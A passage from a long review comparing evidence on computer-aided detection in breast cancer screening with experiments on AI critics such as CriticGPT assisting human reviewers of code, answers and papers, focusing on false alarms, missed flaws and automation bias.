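Clinic records cover ordinary screening, where cancers are rare and the radiologist's decision affects a real patient. Their weaknesses are that clinics chose whether to buy CAD, and that the records show which women the radiologists recalled but not what the software had marked.

### More recalls after clinics adopted CAD

*NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) reports on a study of 43 US mammography facilities led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. The team matched 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 with the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year. Seven of the facilities started using the CAD program ImageChecker during this period, so the team could compare their results before and after.

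The recall rate at these seven facilities, meaning the share of mammograms after which women had to come back for tests, rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. Biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, and cancers found rose from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. The increase in cancers found could easily be due to chance.

After clinics introduced computer-aided detection (CAD), the share of cancers that radiologists found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%. With 5.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, that is 0.19 more cancers found per 1,000, or one for about every 170 extra recalls. Fenton's team estimated 157. Dividing the 31 extra recalls per 1,000 by the 0.05 extra cancers found gives 620, which is too pessimistic because slightly fewer of the women screened after the change had cancer (5.0 per 1,000, compared with 5.2). The rise in the share of cancers found was not statistically significant, so CAD may not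 have helped radiologists find any more cancers.

Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Combined with the change in sensitivity, this means discrimination (d') was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after it, while the threshold (c) fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The radiologists had become more willing to recall women and were about as good as before at telling who had cancer. If only their threshold had changed, they would have found 84.4% of cancers at the new specificity, almost exactly the share they did find. But the sensitivity after CAD is based on only 156 cancers. Its 95% confidence interval is 77% to 89%, which corresponds to a d' between about 1.9 and 2.4.

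Fenton's team reached a conclusion less favourable to CAD when they analysed all 43 facilities. After they adjusted for differences between the women, radiologists and facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. This analysis used the radiologists' graded assessments, so it could detect a loss of discrimination that recall decisions alone don't show. However, it also relied on comparisons with facilities that never had CAD. Patients at those facilities were older and had denser breasts, and the adjustment may not have removed every difference.

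The team's adjusted results for recall decisions show no such loss. CAD multiplied the odds of recalling a woman with cancer by 1.46 and the odds of correctly passing a healthy woman by 0.68. The product of the two is 0.99, where 1 would mean no change in how well radiologists told the two groups apart. The records are therefore good evidence that radiologists recalled more women after they got CAD, but much weaker evidence that they became worse at recognising cancer.

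After the change, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found. DCIS consists of abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct and may never become dangerous. It often shows up as calcifications, which CAD tends to mark. Invasive cancers found fell from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000 mammograms because fewer of the women had one. The team's counts imply that the radiologists found 78% of the invasive cancers before the change and 80% after it.

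### Objections to the study

Hologic, the company that owned ImageChecker's maker, objected that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Hologic execs assail CAD study as flawed* (2007), Hologic executive Jim Culley put the facilities' average experience at seven months. Fenton told Ridley that it was 18 months, which agrees with the study's total of 124 months of use at seven facilities. Leaving out the first three months at each facility did not weaken the results, and the team found no sign that the effect faded with time. Still, the radiologist Ferris Hall wrote in an editorial accompanying the study that adjusting to CAD could take weeks to years, so 18 months may not have been long enough.

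Other critics said that the study had too few cancers. In AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, a researcher named Gromet argued that small numbers make it hard to show any difference. Fenton's team had acknowledged this, estimating that a proper test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. The objection applies to the results on missed cancers but doesn't explain the extra recalls, which were measured across more than 30,000 mammograms read with CAD.

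The radiologist Stamatia Destounis pointed out that the radiologists at the seven facilities had less experience than those elsewhere. That matters for the comparison across all 43 facilities, but much less for the comparison of the seven before and after they got CAD, because their radiologists and patients were similar in both periods. The seven had also recalled fewer women than other facilities before CAD, so their recall rate might have risen somewhat anyway. But it rose well above the 11.2% rate of the facilities that never used CAD.

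Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors and a paid adviser to ImageChecker's maker, told Ridley that the large number of false marks had caused the drop in accuracy. The American College of Radiology (ACR 2007) attributed the drop to more needless recalls, not to fewer cancers found. D'Orsi's explanation is plausible, but the records can't confirm it, because a facility that buys CAD may already be worried about missed cancers, and that worry alone could raise its recall rate.

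Fenton's group later studied a longer period of use in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), which covers 1.6 million film mammograms at 90 facilities. Of these facilities, 25 adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months. Specificity was again lower with CAD (odds ratio 0.87). At a facility that correctly clears 90% of healthy women, this would mean 13 more needless recalls per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 30 in the first study. Sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same with and without CAD (odds ratio 0.96).

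The smaller rise in needless recalls may mean that radiologists learned to dismiss false marks or that the software improved, as Hologic said it had. The larger study also included many other facilities, so neither explanation is certain. According to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy*, Fenton's group assumed that radiologists used CAD for every mammogram once their facility had it. If radiologists sometimes didn't use it, the study would understate CAD's effects.

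### More missed cancers without more recalls

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covers 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, so the objections about film and early use apply less to it. The 271 radiologists had read about four-fifths of the mammograms with CAD. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD, and recalled 8.7% of women when they used it and 9.1% when they didn't. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

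Of these radiologists, 107 had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They found 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without. After adjustment, CAD roughly halved their odds of finding a cancer (odds ratio 0.53). At about five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, the gap of 6.3 percentage points would mean one more missed cancer for about every 3,100 mammograms.

The next table compares these results with those from Fenton's seven facilities. In each row, d' and c are calculated from the rates.

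| Comparison | Sensitivity, without and with CAD | Specificity, without and with CAD | Discrimination (d') | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's seven facilities | 80.4%, 84.0% | 90.2%, 87.2% | 2.15, 2.13 | 0.22, 0.07 |
| Lehman, all radiologists | 87.3%, 85.3% | 91.4%, 91.6% | 2.51, 2.43 | 0.11, 0.16 |
| Lehman, the 107 who read both ways | 89.6%, 83.3% | 89.6%, 90.7% | 2.52, 2.29 | 0.00, 0.18 |

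The 107 radiologists were slightly more reluctant to recall women when they used CAD, but this accounts for only about one of the 6.3 percentage points. Most of the difference arose because they were worse at telling women with cancer from women without it. Among the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram of a woman with cancer, Lehman and colleagues also found a lower AUC with CAD than without it (0.84 compared with 0.88) over the range of false-positive rates they observed.

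Comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD removes differences in skill, but not differences between their patients. Many of the 107 radiologists worked at one site with CAD and another without it. In the study as a whole, 83% of the mammograms read with CAD were of non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those read without it. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for race, age and time since the last mammogram, but radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult films. The 107 had read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include roughly 230 cancers. The confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.29 to 0.97) almost reaches 1. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup.

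Fenton's first study found more recalls but no increase in missed cancers, while Lehman and colleagues' subgroup missed more cancers with no increase in recalls. False marks could have caused either result, by prompting needless recalls at Fenton's facilities or by drawing the attention of Lehman's 107 radiologists away from unmarked cancers. But Lehman and colleagues suggest that CAD's failure to mark some cancers may explain the second result. They cite Taplin's experiment, in which radiologists found fewer of the visible cancers that CAD had left unmarked. Neither Fenton's study nor Lehman's recorded where the marks were, so their data can't separate the effects of false marks from those of missing ones.

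Some earlier clinical studies had reported much better results for CAD. In many of them, the radiologist recorded a judgement without CAD, then looked at the marks and recorded another. This design can count the cancers that the marks helped to find, but it misses any harm to the first look, such as a less careful search by a radiologist who knows the marks are coming. The most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues cite is a 20% gain in sensitivity. They also cite a 2008 review of ten studies, in which CAD significantly increased recalls without significantly increasing the number of cancers found.

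### CAD in place of a second radiologist

In Britain, two people usually read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the CADET II trial of 31,057 women at three English centres, which tested whether CAD could replace one of the two readers. The researchers randomly assigned women to double reading, one reader with CAD, or both. About 28 in every 30 women had both, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same mammograms.

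Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and a single reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with CAD, a small but statistically significant difference. Replacing the second reader with CAD led to about five more recalls per 1,000 women and no additional cancers found.

CADET II is strong evidence that one reader with CAD can find as many cancers as two readers. It doesn't show how CAD's marks affected the reader who saw them, because no group had a single reader without CAD. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review, cites a British analysis which found that CAD's equipment, training and extra assessments after recalls cost more than it saved in reading time. Single reading with CAD was unlikely to be worth the money unless the technology improved, for example by causing fewer recalls.

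### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a more recent system, Transpara, on women screened in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10.

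*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the recall and detection rates. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

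| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Needless recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 83 more recalls, and 76 of these were of women with cancer. The difference in recall rates was not statistically significant. Per 1,000 women, AI-supported screening led to 1.5 more recalls and 1.4 more cancers found, a far better ratio of cancers found to recalls than at Fenton's seven facilities, which had 31 more recalls and found 0.05 more cancers. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

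Interval cancers are a better test of whether the AI made radiologists miss more cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced them, but it makes a large increase unlikely.

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% overstates the reduction in missed dangerous cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may still help, since most were small invasive cancers and the AI group had no increase in low-grade DCIS, the type least likely to become dangerous.

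### Fewer marks, graded scores and triage

The Swedish researchers had tried to avoid the problems of older CAD. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues say they limited the marks to avoid disturbing the reading or causing more false positives. Transpara gave each suspicious region a score from 1 to 98. It marked only regions that scored above 42, and only on mammograms with a risk score of 8 or more. The radiologists knew the risk score from the start but switched on the marks only after reading the mammogram without them.

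The next table shows how cancers were distributed in an early analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Who read it | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One radiologist, no marks | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One radiologist, marks available | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two radiologists, marks available | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

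Only 23% of the mammograms scored high enough to get marks, whereas older CAD marked most cancer-free mammograms. Transpara also flagged the 490 mammograms with the highest scores as extra high risk, and 136 of them, more than one in four, led to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist therefore has much better reason to take an extra-high-risk warning seriously than a mark from older CAD.

The radiologists were told to recall every woman in the extra-high-risk group unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but over the whole trial they recalled only 39% of these women. Hernström and colleagues attribute the low number of needless recalls to the radiologists' freedom to dismiss the AI's findings.

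The AI group found 20% more cancers than the comparison group in the early analysis and 29% more over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have come to trust the AI more after seeing the test results of women they had recalled. This would be the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, because accurate warnings would have made the radiologists readier to act on later ones. Chance could also explain why the difference grew.

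MASAI doesn't show which of the changes helped, because its two groups differed in the number of readers, the risk scores and the marks. It also didn't compare different rates of false marks. Lång and colleagues note that single reading tends to cause fewer false positives than double reading. The AI's false alarms may therefore have caused some needless recalls that the switch to single reading offset. The radiologists were mostly experienced, and Swedish clinics recall far fewer women than American ones, so the same system might have a different effect in the United States.

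Lång and colleagues wanted the AI's risk scores to influence the radiologists. They expected a low score to make radiologists more reluctant to recall a healthy woman and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. They conclude that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the rate of needless recalls hadn't changed. But that rate would only reveal mistaken compliance, where a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the AI gave her a high score. A radiologist who trusted low scores too much would miss cancers, and might recall fewer healthy women.

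The interval cancer results are more reassuring, but they don't rule out this kind of harm. Suppose an AI gives low scores to 10% of cancers, and radiologists find 39% of these instead of 71%, the difference in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Total sensitivity would fall by 3.2 percentage points. But if the AI also raised detection of the other 90% by four points, total sensitivity would still rise slightly. Radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 low-scoring mammograms, which could be because the AI was accurate and there were few to find, or because radiologists hardly looked.

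A direct test would compare how many cancers radiologists missed on low-scoring mammograms when they knew the score and when they didn't. The researchers did not run Transpara on the other group's mammograms during the trial, but they plan to store the images for reanalysis, so they could score them later and make the comparison.

Other prospective studies also found more cancers with AI, although the gain varied. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists used AI. For mammograms, the recall rate was 6.6%, up from 6.2% in an earlier group without AI, and cancers found rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, cites a study without random assignment in which AI-supported screening found 17% more cancers with 32% fewer false positives. Studies that compare different groups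 of women without random assignment have the same weakness as the older clinic records, because something other than the AI may have changed.

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A false alarm therefore takes up discussion time and may lead to a needless recall, but it can't distract the radiologists during their first reading, and a low score can't reassure them.

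## Experiments with AI critiques of answers and code

OpenAI began testing written critiques on human reviewers before it built CriticGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues showed reviewers, whom they called labellers, a passage, a question about it, and a short summary that answered the question. The labellers had to write as many criticisms of the summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a language model, which they could adopt with a click and edit. Labellers with the critiques wrote about 50% more criticisms and took little extra time.

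A labeller may adopt a wrong critique, so making more criticisms doesn't necessarily mean finding more real flaws. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write some summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Each writer then checked whether the labellers had found the flaw and judged whether their criticisms were valid. The last row of this table follows from the two above it.

| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
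|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Labellers who saw AI critiques reported about 70% more false flaws than labellers working alone, but also about 55% more real ones. About two-thirds of the extra criticisms were valid, only slightly below the 73% for those working alone. If the critiques had only made labellers less selective, the extra criticisms should have been valid clearly less often. The critiques therefore seem to have helped labellers find real flaws they had overlooked.

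The results for sound work are less clear. When labellers reviewed summaries written by the model, they criticised 54% of them without critiques and 78% with them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The model had to write critiques even if a summary was perfect, so some of the labellers' extra criticisms may have been mistaken, but nobody had established which summaries were sound.

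An early version of the experiment varied the number of critiques. Labellers wrote 0.74 criticisms per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. Eight critiques presumably included more bad ones than four, but they didn't overwhelm the labellers. The counts include all criticisms, though, valid or not.

The comparison of planted flaws combines those the model mentioned with those it didn't, so it can't show whether the critiques made labellers search less carefully for other flaws.

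### CriticGPT and planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe the experiments behind CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, the programmers checked that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't enforce this strictly. A second test set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which people had already caught. These were easier to find and less severe than the inserted bugs.

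The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code. Those who worked with CriticGPT started from its comments and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own.

Other programmers from the same pool then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing the source of each. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a trivial complaint (a "nitpick") or a made-up problem, and how good it was overall.

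McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many places CriticGPT flagged. They had trained a second model to predict how highly people would rate a critique. CriticGPT first writes four draft critiques, each of which quotes part of the code and comments on it. The rating model picks the best two, and CriticGPT extends each of these in four different ways. After three rounds of extensions there are 28 drafts, and the program chooses the one with the highest score:

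score = predicted rating + (length bonus × number of places flagged)

A larger bonus favours critiques that flag more places, which catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and made-up problems. Adjusting the bonus is like adjusting how readily a CAD program marks a mammogram. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would help reviewers most, because a proper test would require a separate round of data collection and training for each one. In their main experiments, CriticGPT flagged four places on average.

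Reviewers wrote more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT than without it. The critiques they wrote with it were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer nitpicks and made-up problems, but more of both than the critiques people wrote without help. The reviewers had removed some of CriticGPT's false alarms and left others in.

On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the assisted reviewers' critiques to those of unassisted reviewers 60.4% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to the unassisted reviewers' 62.8% of the time, which is not clearly different. So removing some of the false alarms didn't noticeably improve the raters' overall judgement of the critiques.

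The experiment may also have undercounted the false alarms that got past reviewers. Raters could count a made-up problem only if they recognised it as made up, and a false alarm convincing enough to fool the reviewer might have fooled the rater too. Raters also agreed with each other less about whether a critique contained a made-up problem than about whether it mentioned the known bug.

All the code in both test sets had a known bug, so these results don't show how often CriticGPT leads people to reject sound code. They also don't separate the bugs CriticGPT mentioned from those it missed. Reviewers deleted comments more often than they added them, which could mean that they had stopped searching or that there was little left to find after CriticGPT's review.

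A smaller test did include correct code. Programmers saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Since only one was correct, they couldn't improve their accuracy just by becoming quicker to see flaws. The critiques helped slightly at most, and the effect was not statistically significant. McAleese and colleagues say the critic, an early version, couldn't spot the bugs in these solutions. Many of its comments were presumably wrong or irrelevant, but they didn't noticeably reduce the programmers' accuracy.

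### Issues that the AI review left out

An experiment on code review comes closer to testing the equivalent of an unmarked cancer. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 professional developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers planted an average of four issues in each program, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic bugs. The developers did a third of the reviews without AI help, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT, and a third starting from a review that correctly described every planted issue. The researchers wrote these complete reviews themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told the developers that the reviews came from an AI.

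| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the starting review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Starting issues that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that all the reviews together commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |

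ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had kept all of these and found half of the others themselves, they would have found 71%. Instead they found 50%, the same as developers without AI, which implies that they found only about one in seven of the issues ChatGPT missed. One serious bug it missed was in a number-conversion program, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

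The estimate of one in seven is rough because it mixes an average with a median and assumes that developers kept every correct comment. The issues ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, just as CAD tends to miss the cancers that readers miss. The best test of harm would be to compare how often developers with and without ChatGPT's review found those issues, but Tufano and colleagues report only combined results for all planted issues. Even for these, the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect. After they adjusted for the developers' experience and the type of issue, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of ChatGPT's review runs from halving the odds of finding an issue to doubling them.

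The developers in this experiment found the same share of planted issues whether or not they started from ChatGPT's review. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it cites the experiment as evidence that starting from an AI review is counterproductive because it makes reviewers overlook issues elsewhere in the code. ChatGPT's review may have made the developers better at finding the issues it mentioned and worse at finding the ones it omitted, with no overall effect.

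Tufano and colleagues conclude that the developers mostly focused on the places the AI had pointed out. For one program, three developers working without AI raised eight issues on lines that only one of them mentioned. Three developers who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three such issues. But these counts show where people commented, which may differ from where they looked. Some of the overlap is also automatic, because developers who keep the same AI comment end up commenting on the same line. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with AI as without it.

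The complete reviews are evidence that flags don't always stop people from searching. Developers who started from a complete review reported 5.6 issues in addition to the four planted ones. Developers without AI reported a similar number of issues that weren't planted (7.7 in total, about two of them planted). Tufano and colleagues also cite an experiment with 85 participants in which seeing existing review comments helped people find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

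ChatGPT's reviews were much longer than the complete ones and contained many minor points. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3, with only modest agreement. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found without AI averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. It takes time to read even the points that both developers considered minor, such as ChatGPT's suggestion to add comments explaining a function whose logic it called sound.

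Neither type of AI review saved time. Developers took longer on average with both, but the differences were not statistically significant, and Tufano and colleagues had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. Developers have to check correct comments as well as wrong ones, so even a perfect review may not make the work faster.

The experiment can't show whether false alarms contributed to the missed issues. Tufano and colleagues didn't separate ChatGPT's false comments from its correct ones, and its reviews differed from the complete ones in length and severity as well as in what they omitted.

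### Arguments for wrong answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how people respond to an AI's arguments for an answer that may be right or wrong. Neither study had a critic that pointed out flaws, so they can't show whether people overlook flaws that a critic leaves out. They do show how well people can check a plausible argument on an unfamiliar subject.

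In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, questioned a chatbot, and then answered again. When asked directly, the chatbot gave the right answer to three of the four questions. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% if they had always adopted the chatbot's answer.

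The chatbot persuaded people less when it was wrong. On average, the odds they gave its answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Some participants caught its mistakes by getting it to contradict itself. The half of participants who had first read its arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions it got wrong. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, and their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

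The second study gave people web access and more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

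Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research, but the list didn't improve their accuracy: they got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. A separate group of ten people who saw no AI answers also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main study, and two scored below 60%. People who saw GPT-4's answers may have had such similar scores because many of them followed those answers.

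These results may not apply directly to reviewers who use AI critics. Participants knew that the AI was usually right, so they had more reason to trust it than reviewers would have to trust a critic that raises many false alarms.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested people with critiques that were often wrong. Participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English that were difficult for them. At one stage they saw two AI answers to each question, and at the next they also saw two AI critiques, each of which compared those answers and gave its own. On the mathematics questions, a small model's critiques gave the right answer only 48% of the time. People got 44% right on their own, 53% with the AI answers, and 56% with the critiques as well.

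With a larger model, adding critiques raised accuracy on the mathematics questions from 69% to 70%, and with the small model it raised accuracy on the English questions from 59% to 67%. The mathematics gains amount to only one or two answers out of 64, but the critiques did not make people less accurate overall in these comparisons. Wen and colleagues don't analyse the wrong critiques separately, so these may have misled people on some questions while correct critiques helped on others. The experiment scored final answers, not whether people found flaws that the critiques missed.

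A critique may also influence the overall rating people give a piece of work. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave four researchers the same ChatGPT critique of a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The critique contained no rating. The researchers rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, while the conference's four reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored the researchers' ratings, drawing them towards a common starting point.

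This is very weak evidence of anchoring. Wang and colleagues had chosen the paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed, so a new group would probably have disagreed less even without AI. Two of the four researchers didn't consult the paper, and nobody rated it without the critique. The study had no planted flaws, so it can't show whether the researchers overlooked problems that ChatGPT omitted.

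### Can reviewers reject a false argument more easily than a mark?

Reviewers often reject what an AI critic writes. McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person read the critique and checked the answer, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless.

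Much of this difference may reflect real problems that the first reviewer had missed. But the critic had also selected the answers for the first test, and the people who confirmed the problems had just read an argument that they were real. Without an independent check, the 24% could include false alarms that the reviewer believed.

One of CriticGPT's published examples shows how difficult a false alarm can be to recognise. CriticGPT criticised a short encryption program for importing its encryption library under a name that could be confused with an outdated, insecure library, and for discarding a tag that reveals whether someone has altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments was a hallucinated bug. The comment about the name is probably the false one, because the program does discard the tag and this is a real weakness. Both comments point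 to a specific line and describe a plausible danger, so a reviewer would need to know the library or look it up to tell which is right.

None of these experiments compared the same false alarms with and without an argument, or varied only the share of false critiques. Comparing how often people reject each kind of flag doesn't isolate the effect of an argument either. Mammogram readers dismiss nearly all CAD marks, while the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study dropped only about a fifth of the issues ChatGPT raised. But nearly all CAD marks are false, and many of ChatGPT's comments were probably correct or at least harmless.

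Scoring only the final verdict can also hide the influence of a false argument. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on human oversight of AI has focused on the verdict and given much less attention to whether the judge found the real flaw. A reviewer who rejects buggy code because of an imaginary bug would then count as correct, like a radiologist who recalls a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether people had found the planted flaw, as did McAleese and colleagues.

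The second confirmation-bias study suggests one way an argument could be more persuasive than a mark. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have become more confident in a wrong answer whenever their own research supported any part of its reasoning. A false bug report can also be mostly true. It might correctly describe what each line of code does and be wrong only in assuming that a certain input can reach those lines. A reviewer who checks the first few steps would find them correct and might accept the conclusion.

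## False flags from AI reviewers in everyday use

The harm done by persuasive false alarms depends partly on how many of them AI reviewers produce. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured this for reviews of scientific papers. They tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, except for one reviewer that they tested only on astrophysics. Some of the reviewers were general-purpose models with different instructions, and others were specialised tools, including the team's own, Skepthical.

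The researchers made four copies of each paper. Three contained planted errors, usually four per copy: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics, and one of a more general kind, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the main text. The fourth copy was clean, left as the authors had posted it. The researchers used the planted errors to see what an AI reviewer misses and the clean copies to see how often it raises false alarms. But authors make mistakes too, so a flag on a clean copy may still be right.

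Zubeldia and colleagues left that decision to AI models and software. One model picked out the clear claims of error in each review and ignored points open to interpretation. Two models compared complaints about citations with the cited papers, Python code recalculated disputed numbers, and algebra software checked the mathematics. A panel of three models from different companies was given the paper and judged each remaining flag to be a real issue, a false alarm or ambiguous.

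In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of flags were clearly false for ten of the twelve AI reviewers. In machine learning, the share ranged from 3.5% to 22.7% for nine of the eleven reviewers. The other two, small models that anyone can download, had the highest shares in both fields.

Mathematics flags were much less reliable than the rest. Excluding the weakest systems, 30% of mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. A reader who knows only a tool's overall rate of false flags would therefore trust its mathematics flags too much.

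These figures are less certain than they look. The three panel models often disagreed about general flags (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58), whereas the models that checked reviews for mentions of planted errors nearly always agreed. No person checked the false-alarm verdicts. The software that judged mathematics flags was also part of Skepthical, one of the reviewers in the test.

The instructions made a large difference. For the astrophysics papers, the next table shows the share of planted errors each model found and the share of its flags on clean copies that were false.

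| Instructions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 60.5%, 8.7% | 36.7%, 1.0% | 11.9%, 7.0% |
| Short checklist | 68.9%, 17.1% | 52.5%, 19.3% | 20.9%, 27.3% |
| Long and detailed | 61.3%, 3.4% | 53.3%, 5.2% | 37.3%, 5.6% |

With a short checklist of error types, all three models found more errors, but a larger share of their flags were false, as would happen with a lower threshold for flagging. Claude and Gemini found at least as many errors with the long instructions as with the checklist, and a much smaller share of their flags were false. Finding more errors therefore doesn't always mean raising more false alarms. On the machine-learning papers, though, the long instructions didn't consistently reduce the share of false flags.

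A reader can have less work to do even when a higher share of the flags are false. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the one-sentence instruction, 12 of them false (9%), and 69 with the long instructions, nine of them false (13%). With the long instructions, a reader would have had 62 fewer flags to check, including three fewer false ones.

### What scientists think of AI reviews

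In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours on the ratings, and each worked on papers in their own field. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from three AI models.

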